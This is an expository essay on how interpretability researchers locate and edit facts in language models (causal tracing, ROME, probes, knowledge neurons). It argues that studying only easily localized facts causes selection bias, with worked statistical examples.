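# Selection bias toward easily localized concepts in interpretability research

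## How researchers locate and edit facts in language models

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a language model does by examining its internal computations. In one branch, localization, they look for a small part of the model that holds or produces a given piece of knowledge. Researchers in the neighbouring field of knowledge editing try to change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it gives a new answer about one fact without changing its answers about others.

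Both fields rely heavily on short facts about well-known things, and the stock example is "The Space Needle is in Seattle." Suppose a method finds this fact inside a model and changes it cleanly, so that the model now puts the Space Needle in Paris. That success may show little about how the same model holds the knowledge of how to synthesize a chemical compound. That knowledge includes the reagents, their order, the temperatures, and what to do when a step goes wrong, so no single word can complete it the way "Seattle" completes the sentence about the Space Needle. If researchers mostly study short facts because they are easy to study, their results may describe little beyond the easy cases. Statisticians call this selection bias. Judging how serious it is here requires knowing what the methods do.

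### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the final token and final layer.

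Each layer adds two things to a hidden state. Attention brings in information from other positions, and in the usual left-to-right model those are earlier positions only. It is how the position of "downtown", in "The Space Needle is in downtown", gets any information about the Space Needle. The feed-forward module, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. In symbols, for token position $i$ and layer $l$,

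$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ the contribution of the MLP. Because every layer adds to a running total, an answer can build up over many layers.

The MLP modules hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Each MLP consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each row of the first matrix is a key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second is a value, which makes certain next words more likely. In their illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes "while" more likely. They drew 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students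 to read the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key.

The same experiments showed that a layer's prediction usually combines many memories rather than coming from a single one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

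### The fact triple and causal tracing

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to provide the object. This gives researchers a convenient measure, the probability of "Seattle" as the next token. It also restricts what they can study from the start, because the method only works for knowledge that fits the format.

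Meng, Bau and colleagues based causal tracing on this format in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The method compares three runs of the model on the same prompt.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual. The researchers save every hidden state and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes the same prompt, but the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
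3. **Restored run.** The researchers repeat the corrupted run, noise included, but at one token and one layer they put back the hidden state saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation proceeds from there, and they check how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

They repeat the third run for each cell of the grid. The recovery is the indirect effect of that hidden state:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}[o] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[o]$$

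Here $P[o]$ is the probability of the correct object. The total effect is the whole drop that the noise caused, $P_{\text{clean}}[o] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[o]$.

Meng and colleagues ran this experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using 1,000 facts that the model already completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just one of the model's many hidden states, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss.

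They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer, but the effect at the end of the subject's name was unexpected. A left-to-right model has not yet read the relation, "is in downtown", at that point, so whatever it retrieves there must be information about the Space Needle in general.

Meng and colleagues next measured the effects of MLPs and attention separately. At the last subject token, the effect of the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They restored outputs from ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single module's output did almost nothing. They then restored a hidden state while keeping the MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but freezing attention in the same way produced no similar pattern. They concluded that MLPs in the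 middle layers retrieve stored properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Individual facts did not always follow the average pattern. In a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. When the model was only guessing that a musician played the piano, no run of MLPs at the tokens of the musician's name was decisive.

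Causal tracing gives no useful reading for a fact that the model barely predicts. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) traced the Space Needle sentence in six models of one architecture and got a meaningful result only from the largest, Pythia-12B. The smaller models gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even in the clean run, so adding noise could not lower it much.

### What later tracing found

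Some parts of the 2022 result have held up better than others. The location has been found again in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the main early effect came from MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. They also note that localization tends to be sharper for facts the model predicts with high confidence, so a study that includes only such facts may overstate how sharply facts are localized in general.

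It is less clear how much attention and MLPs each contribute to recalling facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the familiar MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs. Their main Qwen model had 1.5 billion parameters. Park and Jo studied a larger Qwen model and also found an early contribution from attention, but it was smaller than the contribution from the MLPs.

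The most serious challenge is to the idea that a fact sits in particular layers at all. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they let only some layers process Merkel's name and fed the remaining layers activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They then searched for a minimal set of layers, one in which every layer was necessary for the answer "German".

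These sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and they often skipped layers in between. In roughly 80% of cases a second, different set also worked. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They add that the models may never use the backup routes in an ordinary run, so the redundancy could matter less than it appears. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which proposes a way to make a model's output more factual, still starts from the earlier finding that mid-layer MLPs recall facts.

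### ROME: writing a new fact into one layer

Tracing shows which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact, but not how the weights store the fact, so Meng and colleagues tried a second kind of intervention. If an MLP in the middle layers works as a memory, they should be able to overwrite one entry. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), does this by changing the second matrix of a single MLP.

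ROME treats that matrix, $W$, as a store that maps a key to a value, $Wk = v$. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject and represents "Space Needle". The value $v$ is the vector that comes out and carries what the layer adds about the Space Needle. To make the model place the building in Paris, ROME keeps the key and changes the value that $W$ returns for it.

The key comes from running the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averaging the results, so that it does not depend on one particular context. The new value takes more work. An optimization procedure searches for a vector $v_*$ which, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty term keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle stays the same sort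 of thing. No weights have changed yet. Only then does ROME update the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the value the researchers want and the value the matrix returns before the edit. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$, so the edit stores the new fact without error at that layer. The matrix $C$, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia, summarizes how keys vary across ordinary text. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that other keys use heavily, which limits the damage to other memories.

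The update is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it is a matrix of rank one, hence the name. The update can still alter every number in the weight matrix a little.

Two later methods let researchers make many edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads each change over several MLP layers and fits all the new facts together as closely as it can, whereas ROME inserts a single fact exactly. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) introduced a method of the same name that projects each change onto the null space of a sample of keys researchers want to protect, so that the change has no effect on those keys.

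Newer editing methods bring large gains, but only up to a certain number of edits and only on some models. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT had made the new object more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% for ROME, which was applied one fact at a time. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, where MEMIT reached about 66%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced AlphaEdit's score almost exactly, but found that it fell to 49% after 5,000 edits to the same model. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their MLPs are built somewhat differently.

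### How researchers score an edit

Three tests have become standard for these edits. Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Generalization, also called the paraphrase test, measures whether it gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded. Specificity measures whether facts about other subjects have stayed the same. In Meng and colleagues' MEMIT example, an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball. The edited model should then say "baseball" however the question about Jordan's sport is worded, and it should still give the right sport for Kobe Bryant.

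The usual test set is CounterFact, which the ROME paper introduced. It contains 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false replacement. An edit passes the efficacy test if it makes the new object more probable than the old one. This standard is fairly lenient, because a third answer could still be more probable than both. The table shows the ROME paper's results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these records, as percentages of cases passed. In the table, fine-tuning means ordinary further training on the new fact, restricted to one layer.

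| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but damaged many related ones. ROME was better at both teaching the new fact and preserving the related ones, and this combination made the paper influential. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model described Curie as a physician in several contexts and left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged.

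An edit can pass tests of efficacy, paraphrase and specificity and still harm the model. In *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore also test general ability with standard reasoning benchmarks before and after the edit. Suresh and Hariharan's AlphaEdit scores matched the published ones on all three tests, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. They could not establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

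All three tests also use the triple format. A single edit does not even cover the same fact in reverse, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs its own edit. The ROME paper states that it did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. The MEMIT paper lists procedural knowledge, the kind a chemist uses in a synthesis, among the things its format does not cover. The original papers therefore made no claims about the chemist's case, and extending their results to it requires separate evidence.

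### Sparse autoencoders and unlearning

Some localization work starts from the model's internal activations instead of a list of facts. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent these activations using a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in activation space and often matches a concept that people can name.

Unlearning means training or editing a model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Unlike an ordinary edit, which replaces one answer with another, unlearning has to make the knowledge unavailable however a user asks for it.

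## What it means for knowledge to be localized

Calling knowledge "easily localized" has no definite meaning until the researcher names the measure. For example, if a model's knowledge of where the Space Needle stands is easy to localize, this could mean that a few numbers inside the model are enough to read off "Seattle", that interfering with a few internal states changes whether the model answers "Seattle", or that changing one weight matrix makes it answer "Paris". Each of these claims needs its own experiment, and a fact can be easy to localize by one measure but not by another.

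### Reading, intervening and editing

Knowledge is *representationally* localized when researchers can read it from a small set of the model's units. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict, say, which city a building is in. If a probe trained on only twenty neurons does well on buildings outside its training set, those twenty neurons carry the information. The model may not use it, though, and a thousand other neurons may carry it too.

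Knowledge is *causally* localized when intervening on a small set of units changes the model's answer in the expected way. Causal tracing tests whether restoring a few states is enough to recover the right answer. Setting some units to zero in an ordinary run tests whether the answer depends on them. The two tests can give different results if the model can produce the answer another way.

Knowledge is *editably* localized when changing only a small region of the weights makes the model give a new answer, even when the prompt is reworded, without changing its answers about other facts. ROME's edit to a single MLP matrix is the standard example.

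In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the first two notions by information and use. He writes that probing relies on the information a state carries, whereas causal tracing relies almost entirely on how the rest of the network uses that state. The two criteria sometimes agree. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which probes could read whether a black tile lay on a given square. When the researchers changed the internal activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile.

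Causal tracing and methods that read a model's hidden states can point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, using a reading method that needs no trained probe. The method multiplies intermediate hidden states by the matrix that the model normally applies to its last hidden state, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. For the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", causal tracing picked out layer 18, but "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 3. Benz and colleagues suspect that the model was matching "Seattle" to the word "downtown". When they moved "downtown" earlier in the sentence, "Seattle" no longer ranked in the top ten at such an early layer, and causal tracing picked out layer 14.

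Their other example compares reading with editing. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the top-scoring token only at layer 42 of 48. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the country to Germany, "Germany" was the top-scoring token by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old birthplace where the model stored it, the new one should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. It seems more likely that ROME added a strong new signal that overrode the old one. The examples are single prompts that Benz and colleagues chose to demonstrate a software tool, so they show that the measures can diverge but not how often.

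### Why each notion needs a budget and a comparison

All three definitions contain the word "small", so a researcher who claims that knowledge is localized has to specify a numerical limit. Every fact is localized if the limit is the whole model, but hardly any is if the limit is one neuron. The researcher also has to name the unit, which could be neurons, attention heads, layers or sparse-autoencoder features. Chalmers discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of some 34 million available in a sparse autoencoder. It is one unit in the autoencoder, but in the model it is a direction in activity space that may involve many neurons.

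The budget affects the result even when the method stays the same. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of neighbouring MLP layers restored together when tracing facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Restoring more layers produced larger effects, as expected, but it also changed which layer had the largest effect. With a window of ten layers, the result for layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, because the window is cut off at the first layer, while the result for layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore tends to look more important than layer 1, whatever fact is being traced. Ten layers is also more than a third of GPT-J's depth, so the window is "small" only under a loose definition.

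Showing that knowledge is localized also requires a comparison with other sites. A successful edit at layer 6 shows only that an edit can work there. To conclude that the fact is localized to layer 6, researchers need to apply the same method, with the same effort, to other regions of the same size and get worse results. Probes and interventions need the same comparison. For example, a probe on twenty neurons should outperform probes on other sets of twenty.

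*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which layers of Gemma 3 to edit. Edits to the layers selected by causal tracing scored 95.2 for reliability, which alone would look like good evidence for those layers. But edits to the last three layers, a default choice that involves no tracing, scored 94.8. The gap was wider on one of the paper's measures of generalization, 75.0 against 70.9, so tracing did help there.

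### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

Hase and colleagues directly tested whether causal and editable localization are correlated. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J already completed correctly and gave each fact two scores at each of several layers.

The first was the tracing effect, which here means the indirect effect divided by the total effect. A value of 1 means that restoring the MLP outputs around that layer brought the correct object $o$ fully back. They restored five layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token. The other was the rewrite score, which measures how far a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of the new, false object $o^*$, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

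$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}$$

If an edit takes "Paris" from 2% to 99%, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If facts are best edited where they are stored, and tracing finds where they are stored, the correlation should be positive. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects well away from the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing the usual layers still worked on them.

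Hase and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much of the variance in edit success each factor explains. The table gives these percentages for ROME.

| Outcome and facts | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score, all 652 facts | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Rewrite score, 74 facts with concentrated tracing | 92.7 | 2.0 | 92.9 |
| Paraphrase score, all 652 facts | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |

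The layer ROME edited explains 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raises this by 0.1 points. The layer probably explains so much mainly because edits to the last layer go badly. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last. Nearly all edits to the other layers succeeded, so there was little variation left for the tracing effect to explain.

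But that cannot be the whole explanation. The paraphrase score, which tests reworded prompts, varied a lot for reasons other than the layer, yet tracing explained only 2.4 percentage points of the variance. With single-layer fine-tuning, the layer explained 75.6% of the variance in the rewrite score, which also left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added 0.2 points.

If most facts are spread over many layers, any edit would affect part of the fact, and tracing should do better on facts that occupy only a few layers. Hase and colleagues tested this on facts with concentrated tracing effects, where at most three layers besides the one with the largest effect reached half of that maximum. Only 74 of the 652 facts met this criterion, and for these tracing added 0.2 points. The count depends on the three-layer limit, because neighbouring five-layer windows overlap and blur the measured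 effects, and a narrower window might give a different number. Even so, few of the facts that GPT-J completed correctly had a sharp causal location.

Across four editing methods, tracing added at most 0.3 points to the prediction of how well erasing a fact worked, even though knowing where a fact is stored might matter more for erasing it than for replacing it. Erasure is also closer to what unlearning requires. The largest gain in predicting the rewrite score in any condition was 3.2 points, on an artificial task that copies the set-up of causal tracing. In this task, the researchers add noise to the subject and train the model to give the correct answer anyway.

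Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing shows where a change to the weights can override that information. Because each layer adds to a running total, a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. They write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," but leave this as a hypothesis. They do not dismiss tracing, which helped researchers see that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others.

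The result has held up in later work, with some variation between models. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that again found that layer choice predicted editing success better than tracing scores did, and proposes using gradients to choose layers instead. Park and Jo compared tracing with editing layer by layer in two diffusion models. In LLaDA, the layers with high tracing scores were almost exactly those where editing worked well, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The match was looser in Dream, where tracing scores fell after the early-to-middle layers but editing success did not follow the same pattern. The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo averaged over facts and used different facts for tracing and editing. Tracing can identify a good region to edit for the average fact even if it is useless for distinguishing between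 facts.

Measures of the same notion of localization agreed much better. Park and Jo also located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero and by using gradients to estimate each output's influence on the answer. Both methods correlated with causal tracing at 0.90 or above in both models, so the disagreement between tracing and editing in Dream is unlikely to be specific to causal tracing.

### Edits at randomly chosen attention heads

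Interpretability researchers often check a proposed location by editing the model there, and count it as support if the behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how much support this gives, using truthfulness as the behaviour and Alpaca-7B as the model. Alpaca-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each attention module, and each head gathers information from other tokens separately.

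Wang and Veitch began with an existing method that trains a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers, keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts their outputs in the direction that separates true answers from false ones. They found that this improved the model's score on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. The same procedure at 16 random heads, a proper control of the same size, usually had no noticeable effect.

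But the edits were far from the best possible. The researchers had set the size and direction of each shift using the same activity they used to choose the heads, so a head with a poor probe also got a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each set of heads to favour truthful answers as strongly as possible. Training at the 16 located heads worked about as well as training across all the heads, and training at the 16 random heads often did too. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the full training alone, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

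An attention head from which researchers can easily read truthfulness is not the only place to change it, or even an especially good one. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit by itself provides "little to no evidence" that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

This result may not apply to facts. Truthfulness is a broad tendency that affects many kinds of answer, and a model may offer more places to influence it than to change a single fact, such as where a building stands. The edits were also not entirely local. They acted only through the chosen heads, but their strength could depend on the outputs of every head in the same layer. And the located heads kept a slight advantage on a multiple-choice test, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model writes. Still, the experiment shows that a comparison with random sites can mislead if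 the edits are weak.

### Different wordings of the same fact

So far, "the fact" has meant the fact as one prompt expresses it. A person who knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle knows it however the question is worded, and one might expect a localized fact to stay in the same place when the wording changes.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this for "knowledge neurons", individual MLP units that contribute strongly to a particular answer. The idea behind the term is that a fact belongs to a few such neurons. For each fact they took several wordings, found the knowledge neurons for each, and calculated how many of the neurons recurred:

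$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

This measure is lenient, since a neuron counts as shared if it turns up for just two of the wordings. In one model, "has the position of" and "holds the position of" activated much the same neurons for the fact that Suleiman I was Shah, but the same change of verb activated different neurons for the fact that Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor.

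The second kind of fact was more common. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts fell below the chosen consistency threshold under all three methods that Chen and colleagues used to find neurons. A different rule for setting the threshold gave 70%. Consistency scores were low on both sides of the threshold, which matters more than the exact percentage. The inconsistent facts averaged about 0.03, and even the facts classed as consistent averaged less than 0.2.

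The differences affected how well facts could be erased. Chen and colleagues erased facts by setting the weights of the knowledge neurons for one wording to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, the erasure scored 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on others, a gap that testing only one wording would have missed. For consistent facts it scored 0.28 and 0.30, so any effect carried over to other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on other wordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated facts alone fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled.

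Causal tracing is also sensitive to wording. Benz and colleagues traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on which of three sentences they used. These layers are in the same broad region of a 48-layer model, so the result is stronger evidence against assigning a fact to one layer than against the broader mid-layer pattern.

Chen and colleagues speculate that the consistent facts may be those the model has learned especially well. They did not test this. If they are right, a study that uses mostly well-learned facts will find knowledge neurons more stable across wordings than they usually are.

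### Naming the measure in a claim of bias

Facts chosen because they are easy to edit are therefore not necessarily easy to trace. ROME can rewrite nearly all of the 652 facts from GPT-J at layer 6, but about 89% of them had tracing effects spread over more layers than the concentration criterion allows. Keeping only the facts that ROME can rewrite would remove very few, so a fact's inclusion in that sample would be little evidence of how sharply it is localized in the causal sense. Keeping only the facts with concentrated tracing would leave 74, and sharp localization would look universal to a researcher who studied only those.

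A model's confidence in a fact may affect tracing results without affecting how easily the fact can be edited. Park and Jo sorted the facts in each of their four main models into thirds by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. In Llama-3-8B, restoring states at the best site recovered 72.6% of the lost probability for the least confident third and 85.9% for the most confident. In LLaDA, the figures were 17.7% and 31.0%. The most confident third showed the strongest effect in all four models, but in three of them the middle third showed the weakest. These figures do not show whether confident facts are also easier to edit.

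The claim that facts about famous subjects are easier to localize could mean that a probe needs fewer neurons to read them, that tracing gives a sharper peak, or that edits succeed more often and do less damage. Evidence for any one of these does not establish the other two, and a study that uses a single prompt for each fact may miss how much the result depends on the wording.

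## What selection bias is and how it distorts an average

Suppose researchers specify a measure of localization, apply it to a list of facts, and report that 80% of them are localized. The figure describes only that list, but most readers will take it to describe the model's knowledge in general. Whether they are right depends on how the facts got onto the list.

The *target population* is the full set of knowledge items that researchers want to draw a conclusion about, such as every fact a particular model knows about buildings. An *inclusion filter* is a rule that determines which items enter the study, such as "the model answers this prompt correctly". The *outcome* is what the researchers measure for each item. It can be a number, such as a rewrite score, or a yes or no, such as whether a fact meets Hase and colleagues' criterion for concentrated tracing. In the examples below, a fact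 "localizes" if it meets the study's stated criterion.

Selection bias occurs when the way items enter a study makes their average outcome differ from the average for the target population. The average of a random sample also misses the true average by a little, but that error can go either way and, unlike selection bias, shrinks as the sample grows.

### The size of the bias

Let $p$ be the share of the target population that passes the filter. The average over the whole population is a weighted mix of the included and the excluded items:

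$$\bar{Y}_{\text{all}} = p\,\bar{Y}_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,\bar{Y}_{\text{out}}$$

The study reports $\bar{Y}_{\text{in}}$. Subtracting the true average from it gives the bias:

$$\text{bias} = \bar{Y}_{\text{in}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{all}} = (1-p)\,(\bar{Y}_{\text{in}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{out}})$$

The bias is the share of items left out, multiplied by the difference between the average of the included items and the average of the excluded ones. In an invented example, a model knows 500 facts and the filter passes 300 of them.

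| Facts | Number | Localize | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the filter | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Missed by the filter | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All known facts | 500 | 340 | 68% |

The study reports an average of 80%, but the true average across all the facts is 68%. The filter left out 40% of the facts, and their average is 30 points lower than that of the facts it kept, so the bias is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points.

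Because the two factors multiply, the bias is small if either one is small. If the missed facts also localized 80% of the time, the researchers could discard nine-tenths of the population and still get the right average. If the filter missed only 5% of the facts, the same 30-point difference would produce a bias of 1.5 points. The bias is negative when the missed facts localize more often than the included ones.

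Researchers can often estimate $p$, but they seldom know $\bar{Y}_{\text{out}}$, because they don't measure the facts that the filter removes. The reported 80% would be the same whether the removed facts localized 80% of the time or never. The later section on sampling and reporting covers what can be done about this.

### Bias from a filter that ignores the outcome

A filter that doesn't test for localization can still distort the localization rate if passing the filter and being localized both depend on a third factor, such as how famous the subject is.

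Suppose 250 of the 500 facts concern famous subjects and 250 concern obscure ones. The model answers every famous prompt correctly, but only 50 of the obscure ones. Famous facts localize 86% of the time and obscure facts 50% of the time, whether or not the model answers correctly. The study includes only the 300 facts the model answers correctly, and 240 of them localize (215 famous and 25 obscure), or 80%. The 200 excluded facts are all obscure, and 100 of them localize. These figures match the table, including the 12-point bias, even though the filter checked only whether the answers were correct.

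This form of the bias matters most for research on language models. Fame causes bias only if filters favour famous facts and those facts are easier to localize or edit under the named measure, and both conditions need evidence.

### Why more facts do not help

Testing more facts with the same filter makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In the invented example, a 95% confidence interval around the reported 80% runs from about 75.5% to 84.5%, which already excludes the true figure of 68%. If the list were a hundred times as long, 30,000 facts would pass the filter and the interval would shrink to between 79.5% and 80.5%, but the estimate would still be 12 points too high.

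The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (not the Meng of the ROME paper) worked out how costly this can be. Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, writes the bias as a product of three terms:

$$\text{bias} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across the whole population between being included and having the outcome, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula is the earlier identity in another form. In the 500-fact example the terms are about 0.315, 0.816 and 0.466, and their product is again 0.12. Both versions contain the share of the population that the study covers, but not the number of items in the study.

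Meng applied the formula to the 2016 presidential election in the United States. About 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, reported whether they would vote for Donald Trump, but their responses gave an estimate no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400 would. Working backwards from those figures gives a correlation of only about 0.005 between responding and supporting Trump, which is enough to cause this loss of accuracy. Meng warns that more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

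The comparison with interpretability is imperfect because voters can be counted, whereas nobody has a full list of the knowledge encoded in a language model, so researchers often cannot say what share of it they have covered. In both cases, though, a large sample does not by itself correct selection bias. CounterFact's thousands of records give precise averages for CounterFact, but their number alone is no reason to expect the same averages for other knowledge.

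### Facts the model does not know

Some exclusions do not distort an average. If a model never learned where a small-town library is, there is nothing in the model to find. Leaving the library out is then correct, provided the target population is what the model knows.

A wrong answer can have several causes. Suppose the researchers began with 800 facts, of which the model knows 500, and 300 of those pass the filter. The 500 failures include 300 facts the model does not know and 200 it knows but gets wrong on this prompt, and the two groups look the same to the researchers. The model may get a known fact wrong because it answers "Washington State" where the test expects "Seattle", or because it handles the wording badly. Dropping the 300 unknown facts is legitimate, but dropping the 200 known ones causes the 12-point bias.

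A researcher who treats every failure as ignorance will conclude that the filter missed nothing and that there can be no bias. A researcher who treats every failure as missed knowledge will estimate $p$ as 300/800, or 37.5%, when the true value is 60%. The filter can also let in items it should exclude. A model that outputs "piano" for every musician will pass on all the pianists, including those it has no knowledge of, so the study will include items from outside its target population.

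The line between knowing and not knowing a fact is also not always clear. A model may give "Seattle" a probability of 40% after one wording and 3% after another. Researchers therefore need to state a criterion for counting a fact as known, just as they do for counting it as localized. A stricter criterion for knowledge makes the target population smaller.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by limiting their claim to the items they included. In the invented example, "Of the facts this model completes correctly when prompted this way, 80% localize" is true and unbiased, because the target population and the included items are the same. The bias appears when someone drops the qualifying phrase, in the paper's abstract or in a later paper that cites it.

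### Claims that selection can and cannot damage

One good example can establish that some facts depend on a few mid-layer MLPs. It does not matter that the researchers looked for the example where they were most likely to find it. Likewise, one fact with two alternative sets of layers refutes the claim that every fact has a single necessary set, however the researchers chose that fact.

The claim "some facts depend on a few mid-layer MLPs" becomes vulnerable to selection bias without the word "some". It then describes what is usual, so its truth also depends on the facts nobody tested. The same is true of any percentage or average, including the average tracing effects in the first section.

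Selection bias can also distort a comparison between two methods, though people often assume that testing both on the same items prevents this. The bias cancels out if it inflates both methods' scores equally, but otherwise it can reverse their ranking. Suppose again that a study includes 300 facts and misses 200. Method A succeeds on 95% of the included facts and method B on 90%, so A looks better. On the missed facts, A succeeds on 60% and B on 75%. Over all 500, A succeeds on 81% and B on 84%, so the study's results favor the wrong method even though they are correct for every fact it included.

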